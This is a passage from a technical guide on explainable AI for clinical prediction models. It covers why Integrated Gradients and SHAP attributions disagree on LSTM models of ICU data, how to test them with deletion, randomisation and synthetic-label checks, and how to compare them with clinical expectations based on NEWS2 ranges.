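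Lists for a whole cohort can also hide disagreements about individuals. For individual patients in the deterioration data, the longer study reports 84% agreement on the top feature, 20% on the top two and under 3% on the top three. It is unclear what the 84% covers. SHAP on the trees put an administrative feature such as length of stay first for 37% of correctly predicted patients, while Deep Taylor on the network did so for 2.7%. If these were the same patients, the two methods must have disagreed about the top feature for at least a third of them, more than the 16% implied by 84% agreement.

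Brankovic and colleagues also checked whether the top feature matched the vital sign that later set off the alert. It matched for 48% of patients with SHAP on the trees, 69% with SHAP on the network and 73% with Deep Taylor on the network. Changing the method on the same network changed the match rate by 4 percentage points, while changing the model under SHAP changed it by 21. Among patients whose top feature was not administrative, each of the three combinations matched in 75–80% of cases.

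The published version, *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2024), reports a range of 0.47 to 0.8 and concludes that the explanations aren't trustworthy enough to guide treatment. However, checking whether an attribution matches the later alert tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. A model can predict a fall in oxygen saturation from the breathing rate, and a faithful attribution would then highlight the breathing rate and fail to match the alert.

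### Direct comparisons on recurrent clinical models

Neither Australian study used IG or a recurrent network. There is little direct evidence on how far IG and SHAP agree for clinical LSTMs or GRUs, because most studies that run both methods measure something else.

In *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022) predicted death in hospital from the first 24 hours of 43,005 intensive-care stays. They applied IG, GradientSHAP, a version of DeepSHAP and permutation sampling to an LSTM and to a variant with built-in importance scores. To judge each method, they removed the cells it ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how much worse its predictions became. Two methods can get the same score from different rankings, so the scores don't show how often the methods chose the same cells. The study also discarded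 the signs of the attributions.

Its set-up shows how the methods could disagree for reasons other than their own differences. Each baseline was a grid of random numbers between 0 and 1. If the methods drew their baselines separately, they compared the same patient with different inputs. The grid had 24 × 164 = 3,936 cells, so permutation sampling needed 3,937 model runs for a single ordering. On the LSTM, the ranking from permutation sampling did no better than a random one, which may be because it used too few orderings.

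In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran IG and KernelSHAP on three MIMIC-IV tasks, using models that included StageNet, a recurrent network. They compared the methods by removing inputs and did not measure agreement between them. In *Self-explaining Hierarchical Model for Intraoperative Time Series*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2022) applied a partly recurrent model to data from surgical patients. They compared KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP and IG by the squared difference between the summed attributions and the model's output. This checks completeness, but two methods can both pass while dividing the output quite differently among the inputs.

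*Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* (Pardo, Gómez and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing IG and SHAP directly. It explains LSTM predictions in four intensive-care databases with IG, SHAP and occlusion, which replaces one variable at a time with its typical value. The software checks that the three methods agree, and the paper reports that every check passed in all four databases. The methods section describes agreement as all three methods giving the same direction of effect for the most influential variables, and gives no threshold. This test is easy to pass, because almost any method will find that a high vasopressor dose raises the predicted risk of death. It also doesn't measure how closely IG and SHAP agree on the size or timing of an effect.

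*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* measured agreement between methods with Kendall's tau, which is pairwise rank agreement rescaled to run from −1 to 1. It found that DeepSHAP agreed noticeably less with the other methods than they did with each other. Because DeepSHAP only estimates Shapley values, this is a reason to suspect its estimates before blaming Shapley values themselves.

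### How much each method disagrees with itself

A feature agreement of 0.7 between IG and SHAP means little if two runs of SHAP also agree at only 0.7. The analyst should therefore measure the variation within each method first.

For SHAP, this means repeating the calculation with new random samples. Suppose ten runs on the patient in the first table give lactate an average of +0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error is 0.20/√10, or about 0.06, and the 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about −0.04 to +0.24. The −0.25 in the table came from a run with an unusually low estimate. IG's +0.30 is outside the interval, so a real difference remains, but it is about 0.20 instead of 0.55, and there is no longer evidence that the two methods give opposite signs.

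The computing time is manageable for a sample of patients. Fan and colleagues estimated that KernelSHAP would need 300 hours for all 137,778 samples in their mortality task, or about eight seconds each. At that rate, ten runs on 100 patients would take a little over two hours.

Repeating IG with the same settings gives the same answer, so the analyst should use the step-doubling check described earlier. If either method draws its baselines from a sample of patients, the analyst should redraw that sample too.

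Attributions can also change when a model is retrained. Brankovic and colleagues trained their models five times and compared the signs of the SHAP values for individual patients. For deterioration, sign agreement was 0.99 for the leading feature, 0.86 for the top five and 0.58 for all features. For readmission, it was 0.97, 0.75 and 0.41. Retraining therefore rarely changed the sign of the largest attribution but often changed the signs of lower-ranked features.

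In *When Attention Fails*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) trained 1,000 variants of an LSTM with attention, a mechanism that computes weights for different parts of the input, from random starting weights. The models predicted death and classified how ill patients were. For the same patient, the attention scores differed significantly between variants and didn't consistently highlight the same variables at the same times.

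The study tested attention scores, not IG or SHAP. Two retrained networks may compute almost the same risk for every patient while using different internal weights. Their attention scores can then differ a great deal, but IG and Baseline Shapley depend only on the function that the network computes. IG and Baseline Shapley may therefore vary less, although the study did not measure this. An analyst can measure their variation by retraining a clinical LSTM ten times.

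Variation from retraining matters for claims that go beyond one fixed network, but it can't explain why IG and SHAP disagree about that network. If IG and SHAP have a feature agreement of 0.8 on one LSTM, but IG's feature agreement between two retrained LSTMs is only 0.5, the random starting weights affect the explanation more than the choice of method does. A paper that presents the top five features as risk factors for sepsis would then need results from many trained models.

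### A procedure for finding the cause

The order of the steps below matters, because an early mismatch makes the later comparisons meaningless.

1. Confirm that both methods explain the same saved network and the same patient grid, with dropout switched off. Pardo and colleagues' software checks automatically that the explained model is the one that produced the reported results, and that the hours run in the right direction.
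2. Match the output scale, the baseline and the grouping. If SHAP averages over 100 baseline patients, average IG over the same 100. If SHAP treats six-hour windows as players, add up the IG attributions within those windows.
3. Check completeness. A gap reveals an error in IG, GradientSHAP or DeepSHAP, but KernelSHAP and permutation sampling always pass.
4. Reduce the sampling error. Add IG steps and SHAP samples until repeating either calculation changes the attributions much less than switching methods does.
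5. Compute Baseline Shapley exactly for a few groups of inputs, with a single baseline. Ten groups have 1,024 coalitions, each of which takes one model run. Treating each of the 17 variables in the benchmark of Harutyunyan and colleagues as one group, with its flag included, takes 131,072 runs. Compare the result with the summed IG attributions and with the SHAP software's output for the same groups. If the exact values match IG, the SHAP estimate was at fault.
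6. Attribute what remains to interactions, and test that explanation.

The test in step 6 applies the subdivision described earlier to groups of inputs. It splits each group's change into m equal steps, shuffles the steps from all groups together, and averages each group's credit over many shuffles. As m grows, the attributions for a smooth model should approach those of IG. If they don't, there is still an error in the code or the set-up.

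For the invented patient, the methods initially assigned 0.70 log-odds differently. Averaging ten SHAP runs might reduce this difference to 0.25, and using exact Shapley values for the six variables might reduce it to 0.22, in which case most of the original disagreement would be sampling error. If splitting each change into two steps then reduced the difference to about 0.11, and ten steps to about 0.02, interactions would account for nearly all of the remaining 0.22.

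One way to look for the responsible interaction is to take the two variables with the largest disagreement, run the model on a grid of intermediate values for both, and look at how the effect of one changes as the other moves. This is better than switching pairs of variables between their baseline and input values and checking whether their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. That check can flag a simple product such as x₁x₂, which has a large joint effect but causes no disagreement, and it can miss an interaction that affects IG but vanishes at all four combinations of baseline and input values.

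Some of the remaining disagreement may come from unrealistic inputs. IG's path includes inputs where the missingness flag for lactate is between 0 and 1, and SHAP combines one patient's systolic pressure with another's diastolic. The analyst can repeat the comparison with the missingness flags fixed at the patient's own values and the two pressures grouped as one feature. If the disagreement shrinks, the network's behaviour on these inputs was part of the cause.

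### Why averaging the methods hides the cause

Many practitioners have no systematic way to resolve a disagreement. When Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do. Participants chose KernelSHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it.

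The meaning of the average of IG and Baseline Shapley depends on why the two methods disagreed, even though averaging seems more neutral than choosing one of them. The average satisfies completeness, dummy and linearity because both methods do.

If IG and SHAP used different baselines, the average of their attributions corresponds to neither baseline. In the earlier blood-pressure example, averaging +1.0 and −0.5 gives +0.25, which is the attribution for a baseline of 105. That is neither a typical pressure nor this patient's previous one. If SHAP was noisy, averaging it with a converged IG adds half of SHAP's error to an accurate result. If one calculation had a bug, half of the resulting error remains in the average.

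Averaging is hardest to reject when interactions are the only remaining cause of disagreement. For u·p², the average gives urea 5/12, halfway between Baseline Shapley's 1/2 and IG's 1/3. Both methods' values have a justification, but it is hard to think of a clinical question that 5/12 would answer. The analyst can report both values and explain that the effect of urea depends on blood pressure, which the average would conceal.

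Agreement doesn't prove that an attribution is right either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of the training objective, so developers can raise agreement by changing the model. Two methods can also share a limitation. For example, IG and Baseline Shapley both give zero attribution to any value equal to its baseline.

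## Testing whether an attribution is faithful to the model

Since IG and SHAP can agree and both be wrong, the analyst should test each method's attributions against the model before asking clinicians to review them. Suppose a doctor sees a negative attribution for a high lactate and objects that a high lactate is dangerous. The network may have learned something wrong, or the attribution may misrepresent a sensible network, and the doctor can't tell which if nobody has tested the attribution. Approval is equally hard to interpret, because a plausible attribution may be unfaithful. Once an attribution has passed faithfulness tests, a clinician's objection is evidence about the model.

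### Deletion tests

A deletion test replaces the cells that an attribution ranks highest and measures how much the model's output changes. If the model relies on those cells, the output should change a lot. Replacing the lowest-ranked cells should change it very little. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) combine both tests in a degradation score, the average gap between their output curves.

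An invented patient has a predicted risk of 80%. Replacing the three most important cells one after another lowers the risk to 70%, 58% and 49%. Starting instead with the least important cells gives 80%, 79% and 77%. The gaps between the two sequences are 10, 21 and 28 percentage points, so the degradation score, which is their average, is about 0.20. A score near zero means the ranking is uninformative, and a negative score means the lowest-ranked cells matter more than the highest-ranked ones.

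Two related measures replace many cells at once. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted probability after replacing the important cells, here 80 − 49 = 31 percentage points. Sufficiency is the drop after replacing everything else. If the three important cells alone give a risk of 74%, sufficiency is 6 points. A faithful attribution should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. (The second name is confusing, because a low value means that the cells do suffice.)

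Benchmarks often compute these measures for the class the model predicts. In mortality data that class is usually survival, so a cell that "supports the prediction" usually lowers the predicted risk of death. An analyst who wants to know why patients are at risk should compute the measures for the predicted risk of death in every patient, including those predicted to survive.

Forward filling can also make a deletion test misleading. In the earlier example of a lactate measured at hour 8 and copied until hour 30, replacing the cell for hour 15 leaves 21 identical values around it. The output may hardly change, even if the network relies heavily on lactate. A better test deletes a measurement together with its copies and sets its missingness flag to 0, so that the altered grid looks like a record without that measurement.

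### Why cells should go one at a time

Replacing several cells together can hide their effects, because contributions with opposite signs cancel. Suppose a model is additive in log-odds, and for one patient low blood pressure contributes +0.8, good urine output −0.7, a fast heart rate +0.3 and a raised temperature +0.2. Ranking A correctly puts blood pressure and urine output on top, while ranking B wrongly puts heart rate and temperature there. Replacing the top two cells with values that contribute nothing lowers the log-odds by 0.1 under ranking A and by 0.5 under ranking B, so the test favours the wrong ranking.

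| Test | Ranking A (correct) | Ranking B (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Top two replaced together | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Top two replaced one at a time, changes added up | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom two replaced one at a time, changes added up | 0.5 | 1.5 |

When the top two cells go together, the wrong ranking scores five times as high, because +0.8 and −0.7 nearly cancel. *TIMING* therefore introduced two measures that add up the size of each separate change. Cumulative prediction difference (CPD) starts with the cells that have the largest absolute attributions:

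CPD = Σ ‖F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₊₁)‖₁, summed over k from 0 to K − 1.

Here xₖ is the patient's grid after k replacements, F gives the probability of each class, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes across classes. In a two-class model, a one-percentage-point change in risk therefore counts as 0.02. Cumulative prediction preservation (CPP) uses the same sum but replaces the values with the smallest absolute attributions first, so a lower value is better.

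The paper demonstrates the cancellation with a single set of IG attributions for mortality in MIMIC-III. When the cells were ranked by absolute value, replacing the top 10% left the predicted class unchanged for 97.4% of patients. When the same cells were ranked by signed value, the figure fell to 85.5%, which beat every other method in that comparison. It fell because the replaced cells all pushed the prediction in the same direction, not because the attributions had improved. CPD was higher for the absolute ranking (0.342) than for the signed one (0.248), which reversed the order of the two rankings.

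The main comparison used a single-layer GRU and 48-hour grids of 32 variables, or 1,536 cells. The table shows CPD after replacing 50 cells (about 3% of the grid) and comprehensiveness after replacing 20% of the cells at once. Every replacement value was zero.

| Method | CPD | Comprehensiveness (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.366 | 0.4 |
| IG, absolute values | 0.342 | 0.1 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.327 | 0.6 |
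| ExtremalMask | 0.204 | 23.4 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.142 | 0.0 |
| ContraLSP | 0.013 | 12.7 |

ExtremalMask and ContraLSP, which both learn masks, score far better than IG on comprehensiveness and far worse on CPD. According to *TIMING*, such methods tend to give zero importance to cells that count against the prediction, so the effects of the cells they select don't cancel out. That is useful for finding the cells that support the prediction, but it is a serious omission if a clinician wants to know both what raised the risk and what lowered it.

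TIMING scored 0.024 higher than IG, and each score has a standard error of 0.021. Both methods ran on the same data splits, so the difference may be more certain than those errors suggest, but it is small. DeepLIFT scored less than half as much as IG, which fits the earlier finding that its rules work poorly with multiplicative gates.

CPD uses only absolute values, so reversing the sign of every attribution would leave the score unchanged. To test the signs, the analyst can replace only the cells with positive attributions and check that the predicted risk falls, then replace only those with negative attributions and check that it rises.

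CPD also depends on how strongly the network reacts to altered data in general, so it is only useful for comparing methods on the same model. On the same mortality task, IG scored 0.103 on a transformer, 0.342 on the GRU and 0.925 on a convolutional network, but this doesn't mean that IG explains convolutional networks best.

### The replacement value changes the score

In *Delta-XAI*, Kim and colleagues measured the effect of the value used to replace deleted cells. They used SWING attributions for an LSTM on MIMIC-III throughout and changed only that value. Their out-of-distribution score is the error of a generative model, which is larger for inputs unlike real records. They multiply CPD by 1,000.

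| Replacement | CPD | Out-of-distribution score |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 28.12 | 0.840 |
| Averages | 14.85 | 0.222 |
| Forward filling | 12.98 | 0.093 |

Replacing removed values with zeros more than doubled the score compared with forward filling. The increase can't come from better attributions, so it probably reflects how the network responds to unusual inputs. Kim and colleagues therefore used forward filling in their benchmark.

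Forward filling produces realistic grids, but the test then measures only the effect of a reading's change from the previous one, not the effect of its level. It therefore misses long-standing problems, as does a baseline taken from the patient's earlier window.

The choice can also change which method scores better. Suppose a linear model adds 0.4 to the log-odds per mmol/L of lactate and subtracts 0.02 per mmHg of systolic pressure, and IG uses average values as its baseline.

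| | Lactate | Systolic pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's value now | 4.0 | 100 |
| Average value | 2.5 | 118 |
| Previous value | 4.0 | 112 |
| IG attribution | +0.60 | +0.36 |
| Fall in log-odds when the average replaces it | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Fall in log-odds when the previous value replaces it | 0 | 0.24 |

IG's ranking is perfect when deleted values are replaced with averages, but its top cell is wrong when they are forward-filled, even though the model and attributions are the same. Replacing values with averages favors IG because IG uses the same baseline, and forward filling favors methods that use the patient's past as a baseline.

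The same sensitivity appears in real models. In *TIMING*, replacing cells with averages instead of zeros cut the TIMING method's lead over IG from 0.024 to 0.005. With 10% of the cells replaced, IG was ahead of GradientSHAP when using zeros (0.549 against 0.522) and slightly behind when using averages (0.243 against 0.250), though both gaps are within the standard errors. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) ranked more than 15 attribution methods by deletion score on an image classifier, using noise, constants, local averages and other replacements. The ranking depended heavily on the replacement, and the paper shows that the best method varies with it even for linear models.

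A more elaborate remedy is to generate realistic replacements. Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, explain heartbeat recordings and other series by regenerating each missing region with a statistical model. They score every method twice, once with realistic replacements and once with a neutral filler that isn't meant to look real. On one synthetic dataset, their own method had the best score with realistic replacements, 0.872, but scored −0.184 with the neutral filler. They call the danger of testing a method with its own replacement rule a "teaching-to-the-test trap". Their models were convolutional, but the trap doesn't depend on the architecture.

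### What the clinical benchmarks found

The MIMIC-IV benchmark by Fan and colleagues is the broadest recent comparison of IG and SHAP on hospital records. They trained StageNet (a recurrent network), StageNet with an added attention layer, and a transformer on each of three tasks, which were predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). They explained about 1,000 randomly chosen samples per task and scored each method by comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency). The attribution for the invented patient above would score 0.31 × 0.94, about 0.29.

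IG beat KernelSHAP in 7 of the 9 combinations of model and task. Both beat a random ranking in all 9, so KernelSHAP's attributions were still informative. DeepLIFT did worse than the random ranking in 3 of the 9, all on models with attention. A method that weights attention maps by their gradients beat IG in 4 of the 6 combinations where it applied, but it only works on models with attention layers.

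The methods differed more clearly in computing time. LIME would take an estimated 64 hours to explain all the mortality samples, compared with 300 hours for KernelSHAP. IG was 36% faster than LIME, so it would take more than 40 hours. The gradient-weighted attention method was about 15 times faster than IG. Fan and colleagues recommend against using KernelSHAP and LIME for deep clinical models.

The count of 7 out of 9 needs some caution because it doesn't show the margins, and the nine combinations share data and architectures, so they aren't independent trials. The transformer predicted length of stay with only 24% accuracy, compared with about 58% for the others. The ketoacidosis models had F1 scores (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of at most 0.17. Ketoacidosis is rare, so a random 1,000 samples will include few patients who had it. Fan and colleagues also don't report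 which values replaced the deleted inputs, and they replaced inputs together, so opposing effects could cancel.

In *Delta-XAI*, Kim and colleagues got different results when they explained hourly changes in an LSTM's prediction of death within 24 hours, using MIMIC-III and forward filling. The scores below, again multiplied by 1,000, are for 50 replacements.

| Method | CPD (higher is better) | CPP (lower is better) |
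|---|---|---|
| SWING | 23.87 | 17.76 |
| TIMING | 14.99 | 31.22 |
| GradientSHAP | 13.73 | 32.97 |
| IG | 13.42 | 33.55 |

IG and GradientSHAP scored almost the same, whereas Fan and colleagues found that IG did much better than SHAP. These results needn't conflict, because the two benchmarks tested different versions of SHAP. GradientSHAP is a version of IG, so similar scores are unsurprising. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by sampling, and on a large grid much of its ranking may be sampling error. The benchmarks also differed in their models, their scoring methods and the quantity explained (a prediction in one, a change in prediction in the other). Neither included exact Shapley values, so neither can show whether IG or the Shapley value is more faithful to a clinical LSTM.

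The near tie between IG and GradientSHAP does not hold in other tests. On the PhysioNet 2019 sepsis data, *Delta-XAI* reports a CPD of 2.68 for IG and 1.60 for GradientSHAP. In *DeltaSHAP*, Kim and colleagues used the same MIMIC-III task with a different LSTM, but replaced the top 25% of the variables at the latest time step and averaged CPD over the successive replacements. IG scored 13.46 and GradientSHAP 6.20. GradientSHAP depends on its random baselines and number of samples, so its settings may explain part of the difference, but neither paper investigates the cause.

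### Testing the tests

*Delta-XAI* reports a higher CPP than CPD on MIMIC-III for all 14 methods it compared with SWING. This means that replacing the 50 cells ranked least important changed the output more than replacing the 50 ranked most important. Taken at face value, IG ranked the cells worse than chance, which is hard to reconcile with the MIMIC-IV results, where it clearly beat random rankings.

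A plausible explanation is that IG's baseline didn't match the values that replaced deleted cells. IG compared each cell with zero, but forward filling replaced it with the previous value, as in the lactate example. SWING's baseline, the patient's preceding window, matches this deletion rule much better. In an ablation consistent with this explanation, removing SWING's past-window baseline and its path through past windows raised its CPP for changes over 24 hours from 60.29 to 104.05, close to ordinary IG's 103.48.

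The ablation can't show whether past windows make attributions more faithful or merely suit the test. Scoring all the methods with averages as well as forward filling would help tell which. SWING's lead also depends on the time gap. For changes over 24 hours, its CPD was 41.07, below IG's 45.75 and TIMING's 58.83, although its CPP remained the best.

(The paper also gives SWING a CPD of 12.98 with forward filling in the replacement experiment and 23.87 in the main comparison, without explaining the difference. It is safer to compare scores only within each experiment.)

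TIMING and SWING do well on measures from their own developers, and *GRAIL* tests its own method with its own generator. A team that designs both the method and the test can easily build the same assumption into both. This practice isn't improper, since people who notice a flaw in a measure often try to fix the methods too.

Controls make any deletion test more informative. *NVExplain* (2026), which explains forecasts, counts a test as passed only if the effect of replacing the top-ranked time steps reaches a minimum size and is clearly larger than the effects of replacing both random and bottom-ranked ones. The table shows the percentage of tests passed on four datasets.

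| Dataset | Random ranking | IG | TimeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers | 13.9 | 83.8 | 99.1 |
| Exchange rates | 17.3 | 83.8 | 67.6 |
| Influenza-like illness | 17.0 | 76.1 | 44.4 |
| Weather | 7.4 | 48.5 | 64.8 |

Both methods beat the random ranking on every dataset, but each outperforms the other on two. A benchmark on one hospital task is therefore weak evidence about which method will be more faithful on another.

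Average scores can also hide failures in one group of patients. Baer and colleagues found that deletion scores differed between predicted classes, probably because classifiers associate some replacement values with a particular class. If a mortality model associates average values with survival, inserting them will lower the predicted risk of a very sick patient but barely change that of a patient already predicted to survive. They propose subtracting a penalty for the gap between classes from the average. If the score is a perfect 1 in one class and 0 in the other, the average is 0.5 and the penalised score is 0.

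In a clinical dataset, the large group of stable patients can dominate the average. Kim and colleagues report IG's CPD separately for predictions that changed by at least 10 percentage points (281.32) and for the rest (11.44). The overall score of 13.42 implies that the large changes made up only about 0.7% of the cases. It therefore mostly describes patients whose predicted risk changed little, while clinicians are more likely to want an explanation for the large changes.

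### Checks that don't depend on deletion

An attribution should change when the model does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tests this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once, layer by layer, or in a single layer, and comparing the attributions before and after. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes a related check that retrains the model on shuffled labels. Some popular attribution methods for images produced much the same attributions regardless of the weights or labels, so they could not have been explaining what the network had learned.

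IG passed this check in an image classifier. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the rank correlation between its original and new maps fell close to zero as soon as the last layer had random weights. DeepSHAP was also sensitive to the weights. The outcome depends partly on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used new image tasks designed for the check, and a method that had failed the original version passed on them.

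For each cell in a clinical grid, IG multiplies the average gradient by the cell's distance from its baseline value, which doesn't depend on the weights. A heart rate three standard deviations from the baseline will therefore tend to get a larger absolute attribution than one 0.1 standard deviations away, even in a random network. As a result, absolute attributions from the trained and randomised networks may be correlated even though IG is working correctly. Dividing each attribution by the distance leaves the average gradient, which gives a cleaner comparison.

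This test catches a method that ignores the network, or software that has loaded the wrong model, but passing it doesn't show that the attributions are accurate.

Retraining is another way to avoid testing a model on inputs unlike its training data. The analyst deletes the top-ranked cells and trains a new model on the altered data, as Meng and colleagues did on MIMIC-IV. The new model's training data then includes the replacement values.

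But retraining tests how much information the deleted cells held, not whether the original model used them. If a network relies on systolic pressure and those values are deleted, a retrained network can use mean pressure instead and predict just as well, which would make a faithful attribution look wrong. The pattern of deletions can also reveal the outcome. If the attributions lead the analyst to delete lactate mainly in patients who died, the new model can learn that a missing lactate predicts death. Another option is to include random deletions when training the original model, which Baer and colleagues report one earlier team did. The attributions then apply to that model, not to one trained without deletions.

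Researchers can use synthetic data to check an attribution against a known answer. In the Delayed Spike data that Kim and colleagues used, the label switches from 0 to 1 two steps after a spike in one of three variables. If a model has learned this rule, a faithful attribution should highlight the spike rather than the time step when the label changes.

Knowing what generated the labels doesn't tell us what the network uses. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) hid level shifts, pulses, waves and trends in series of 150 steps and trained two convolutional networks to classify them. They compared a deletion score with a measure of how well the attributions located the hidden pattern. The two were at most weakly correlated, with rank correlations from −0.18 to 0.29. The location measure favoured one class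 in seven of the eight datasets, while the deletion score favoured the other class in six.

Baer and colleagues point out that a network may detect a level shift from its edges alone. An attribution that highlights only the edges would then be faithful but would get a poor location score. *TIMING* reports a similar mismatch between location and faithfulness scores. On synthetic data in which the relevant variable switches over time, ContraLSP scored higher than IG on a measure of recall for the relevant cells (0.851 against 0.433) but lower on CPD (0.158 against 0.196).

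*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) found that no method it tested on time series closely matched the known drivers. It suggests that SHAP may have performed worse because the team used a small background set to keep the computation manageable.

An analyst can reduce the ambiguity by training the model on real patient data with labels whose cause is known. For example, the analyst could keep the measurements but replace each recorded outcome with a label that is 1 if systolic pressure fell below 90 between hours 10 and 15, and 0 otherwise, then train the same kind of LSTM on these labels. Before looking at any attributions, the analyst checks that the network predicts well on new patients and that raising only those low pressures above 90 changes its prediction from 1 to 0. If the network passes both checks, it responds to those pressures,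 and an attribution that ignores them has failed. Otherwise, the test can't show whether the attribution method is faithful. The early-signal experiment by Ismail and colleagues had this problem because their LSTM had never learned the signal.

### A minimum set of tests

The cheapest tests come first, because a failure there makes the later ones pointless.

1. Complete the earlier checks of the saved model, the output scale and the numerical error.
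2. Randomise the weights and recompute the attributions for a few dozen patients. If the average gradients (for IG) or the signed attributions (for SHAP) hardly change, look for a bug.
3. Run a deletion test on a few hundred patients. Replace 50 measurements one at a time in order of absolute attribution, then in reverse order, then in ten random orders. Do this with forward filling and again with average values. CPD should exceed both CPP and the random result under both replacements.
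4. Replace the positively attributed measurements alone, then the negatively attributed ones alone, and check that the risk moves in the expected direction.
5. Report steps 3 and 4 separately for high-risk and low-risk patients, and for large and small changes if the attributions explain changes. Compare IG with SHAP patient by patient, since differences between patients are usually much larger than differences between methods.
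6. Plant a driver in real grids and check that each method finds it.

Step 3 takes 1,200 model runs per patient (12 orders × 50 replacements × 2 replacement values), about a third of the runs needed for a single SHAP ordering of 3,648 cells. Retraining without the top-ranked variables is worth adding only if the study makes a claim about the data, such as that lactate is necessary for predicting sepsis.

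An attribution that passes step 3 with only one of the replacement values may still be correct. If IG with an average baseline passes with averages but fails with forward filling, it may correctly describe how the patient differs from the average but show little about what changed in the last hour. The analyst can show the attribution to clinicians as long as the display states which comparison it makes.

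## Checking attributions against clinical knowledge

Once an attribution has passed tests against the model, clinicians can judge whether the model's behaviour makes medical sense. They should write down what they expect before they see any results, because almost any result is easy to justify afterwards. For example, Na Pattalung and colleagues found that respiratory rate was the most important vital sign in eICU, a database from many American hospitals, but second to last in MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. They suggested that eICU's frequent automatic readings, summarised by their median, reflect a patient's condition better than hourly readings checked by nurses. That may be right, but if the ranking had been reversed, one could have argued just as easily that nurses' checks remove the noise from automatic readings.

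### Writing down the expectations

At least two clinicians should work independently and then settle their differences. They need to know which output the model predicts, which patients it covers and which baseline the attributions use. For each vital sign, they record:

- the direction in which an abnormal value should move the predicted risk
- the range of values where the risk should change
- the plausible delay between an abnormal value and a deterioration
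- known exceptions, such as drugs that alter the reading.

An early warning score is a good starting point. NEWS2, which the Royal College of Physicians in London published in 2017, gives each vital sign 0 to 3 points, with more points for more worrying values. The ranges below come from NEWS2, but the delays and exceptions are illustrative, and local clinicians should replace them with their own.

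| Vital sign | Range with 0 points | Where the risk should rise | Plausible delay | Known exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats/min) | 51–90 | U-shaped: 50 or lower, 91 or higher | Minutes to a day | Beta blockers, pacemakers, pain |
| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | U-shaped: 110 or lower, 220 or higher | Minutes to hours | Long-standing high blood pressure, vasopressors |
| Respiratory rate (breaths/min) | 12–20 | U-shaped: 11 or lower, 21 or higher | Hours to a day | Ventilators that set the rate, opioids |
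| Oxygen saturation (%) | 96 or higher | 95 or lower; U-shaped for patients on oxygen with a target of 88–92 | Minutes to hours | Oxygen therapy, some chronic lung diseases |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | U-shaped: 36.0 or lower, 38.1 or higher | Hours to days | Paracetamol, active cooling, dialysis |

The U-shapes matter because many summaries assume that risk moves in one direction. Suppose temperatures of 35, 36, 37, 38 and 39 get attributions of +0.4, +0.1, 0, +0.1 and +0.4. The model correctly treats both low and high temperatures as dangerous, but the correlation between temperature and attribution is zero. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, used such correlations to compare attribution methods for a network that recommends insulin doses. They criticized SHAP for showing no significant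 association with age, and IG for showing none with kidney function. A correlation near zero can mean that the method missed an effect or that the effect isn't linear.

The clinicians should also agree in advance on what counts as a failure. For example, they might require systolic pressure to have a positive attribution in at least 80% of patients whose systolic pressure is 90 or lower, when the baseline pressure is 120.

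### From the cohort to the single patient

The comparison starts with several hundred test patients. For each vital sign, the analyst groups the readings by NEWS2 range and reports each group's median attribution and the percentage of attributions that are positive. Published papers usually rank features by average absolute attribution, but that ranking isn't enough because it would look the same if the model treated low blood pressure as a good sign.

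The analyst should next check individual patients, because opposite errors can cancel out in an average. These patients should be drawn at random from each of four groups: true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. Clinicians compare each patient's attributions with the table and mark every violation before discussing possible reasons.

Finally, the analyst aligns patients by a clinical event, such as the start of oxygen therapy, and checks whether each attribution rises and fades within a plausible delay. If a brief, fully resolved drop in blood pressure still adds to the predicted risk three days later, the analyst should find out why.

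Some apparent violations come from splitting credit among measurements of the same thing. Mean arterial pressure is roughly two thirds of the diastolic pressure plus one third of the systolic, so a model that receives all three can compute the same risk in several ways. For example, if the baseline is 120/75 with a mean of 90, and the patient has 90/60 with a mean of 70, the model can get the 20-point drop from the mean itself or calculate it from the other two pressures.

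| Pressure | Attribution in model A | Attribution in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | +1.0 | +1.6 |
| Diastolic | 0 | −0.3 |
| Systolic | 0 | −0.3 |
| Total | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Model A subtracts 0.05 from the log-odds per mmHg of mean pressure. Model B subtracts 0.08 per mmHg of mean pressure and adds 0.02 per mmHg of diastolic and 0.01 per mmHg of systolic. The two models give the same prediction whenever mean pressure equals two-thirds of diastolic plus one-third of systolic, but in model B a low systolic pressure seems to protect the patient. Clinicians should therefore judge the total attribution for blood pressure first. A negative share for one of the three pressures is a reason to display it carefully, but it is not evidence that the model has learned the wrong relationship between low blood pressure and risk.

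### When a rising oxygen saturation raises the risk

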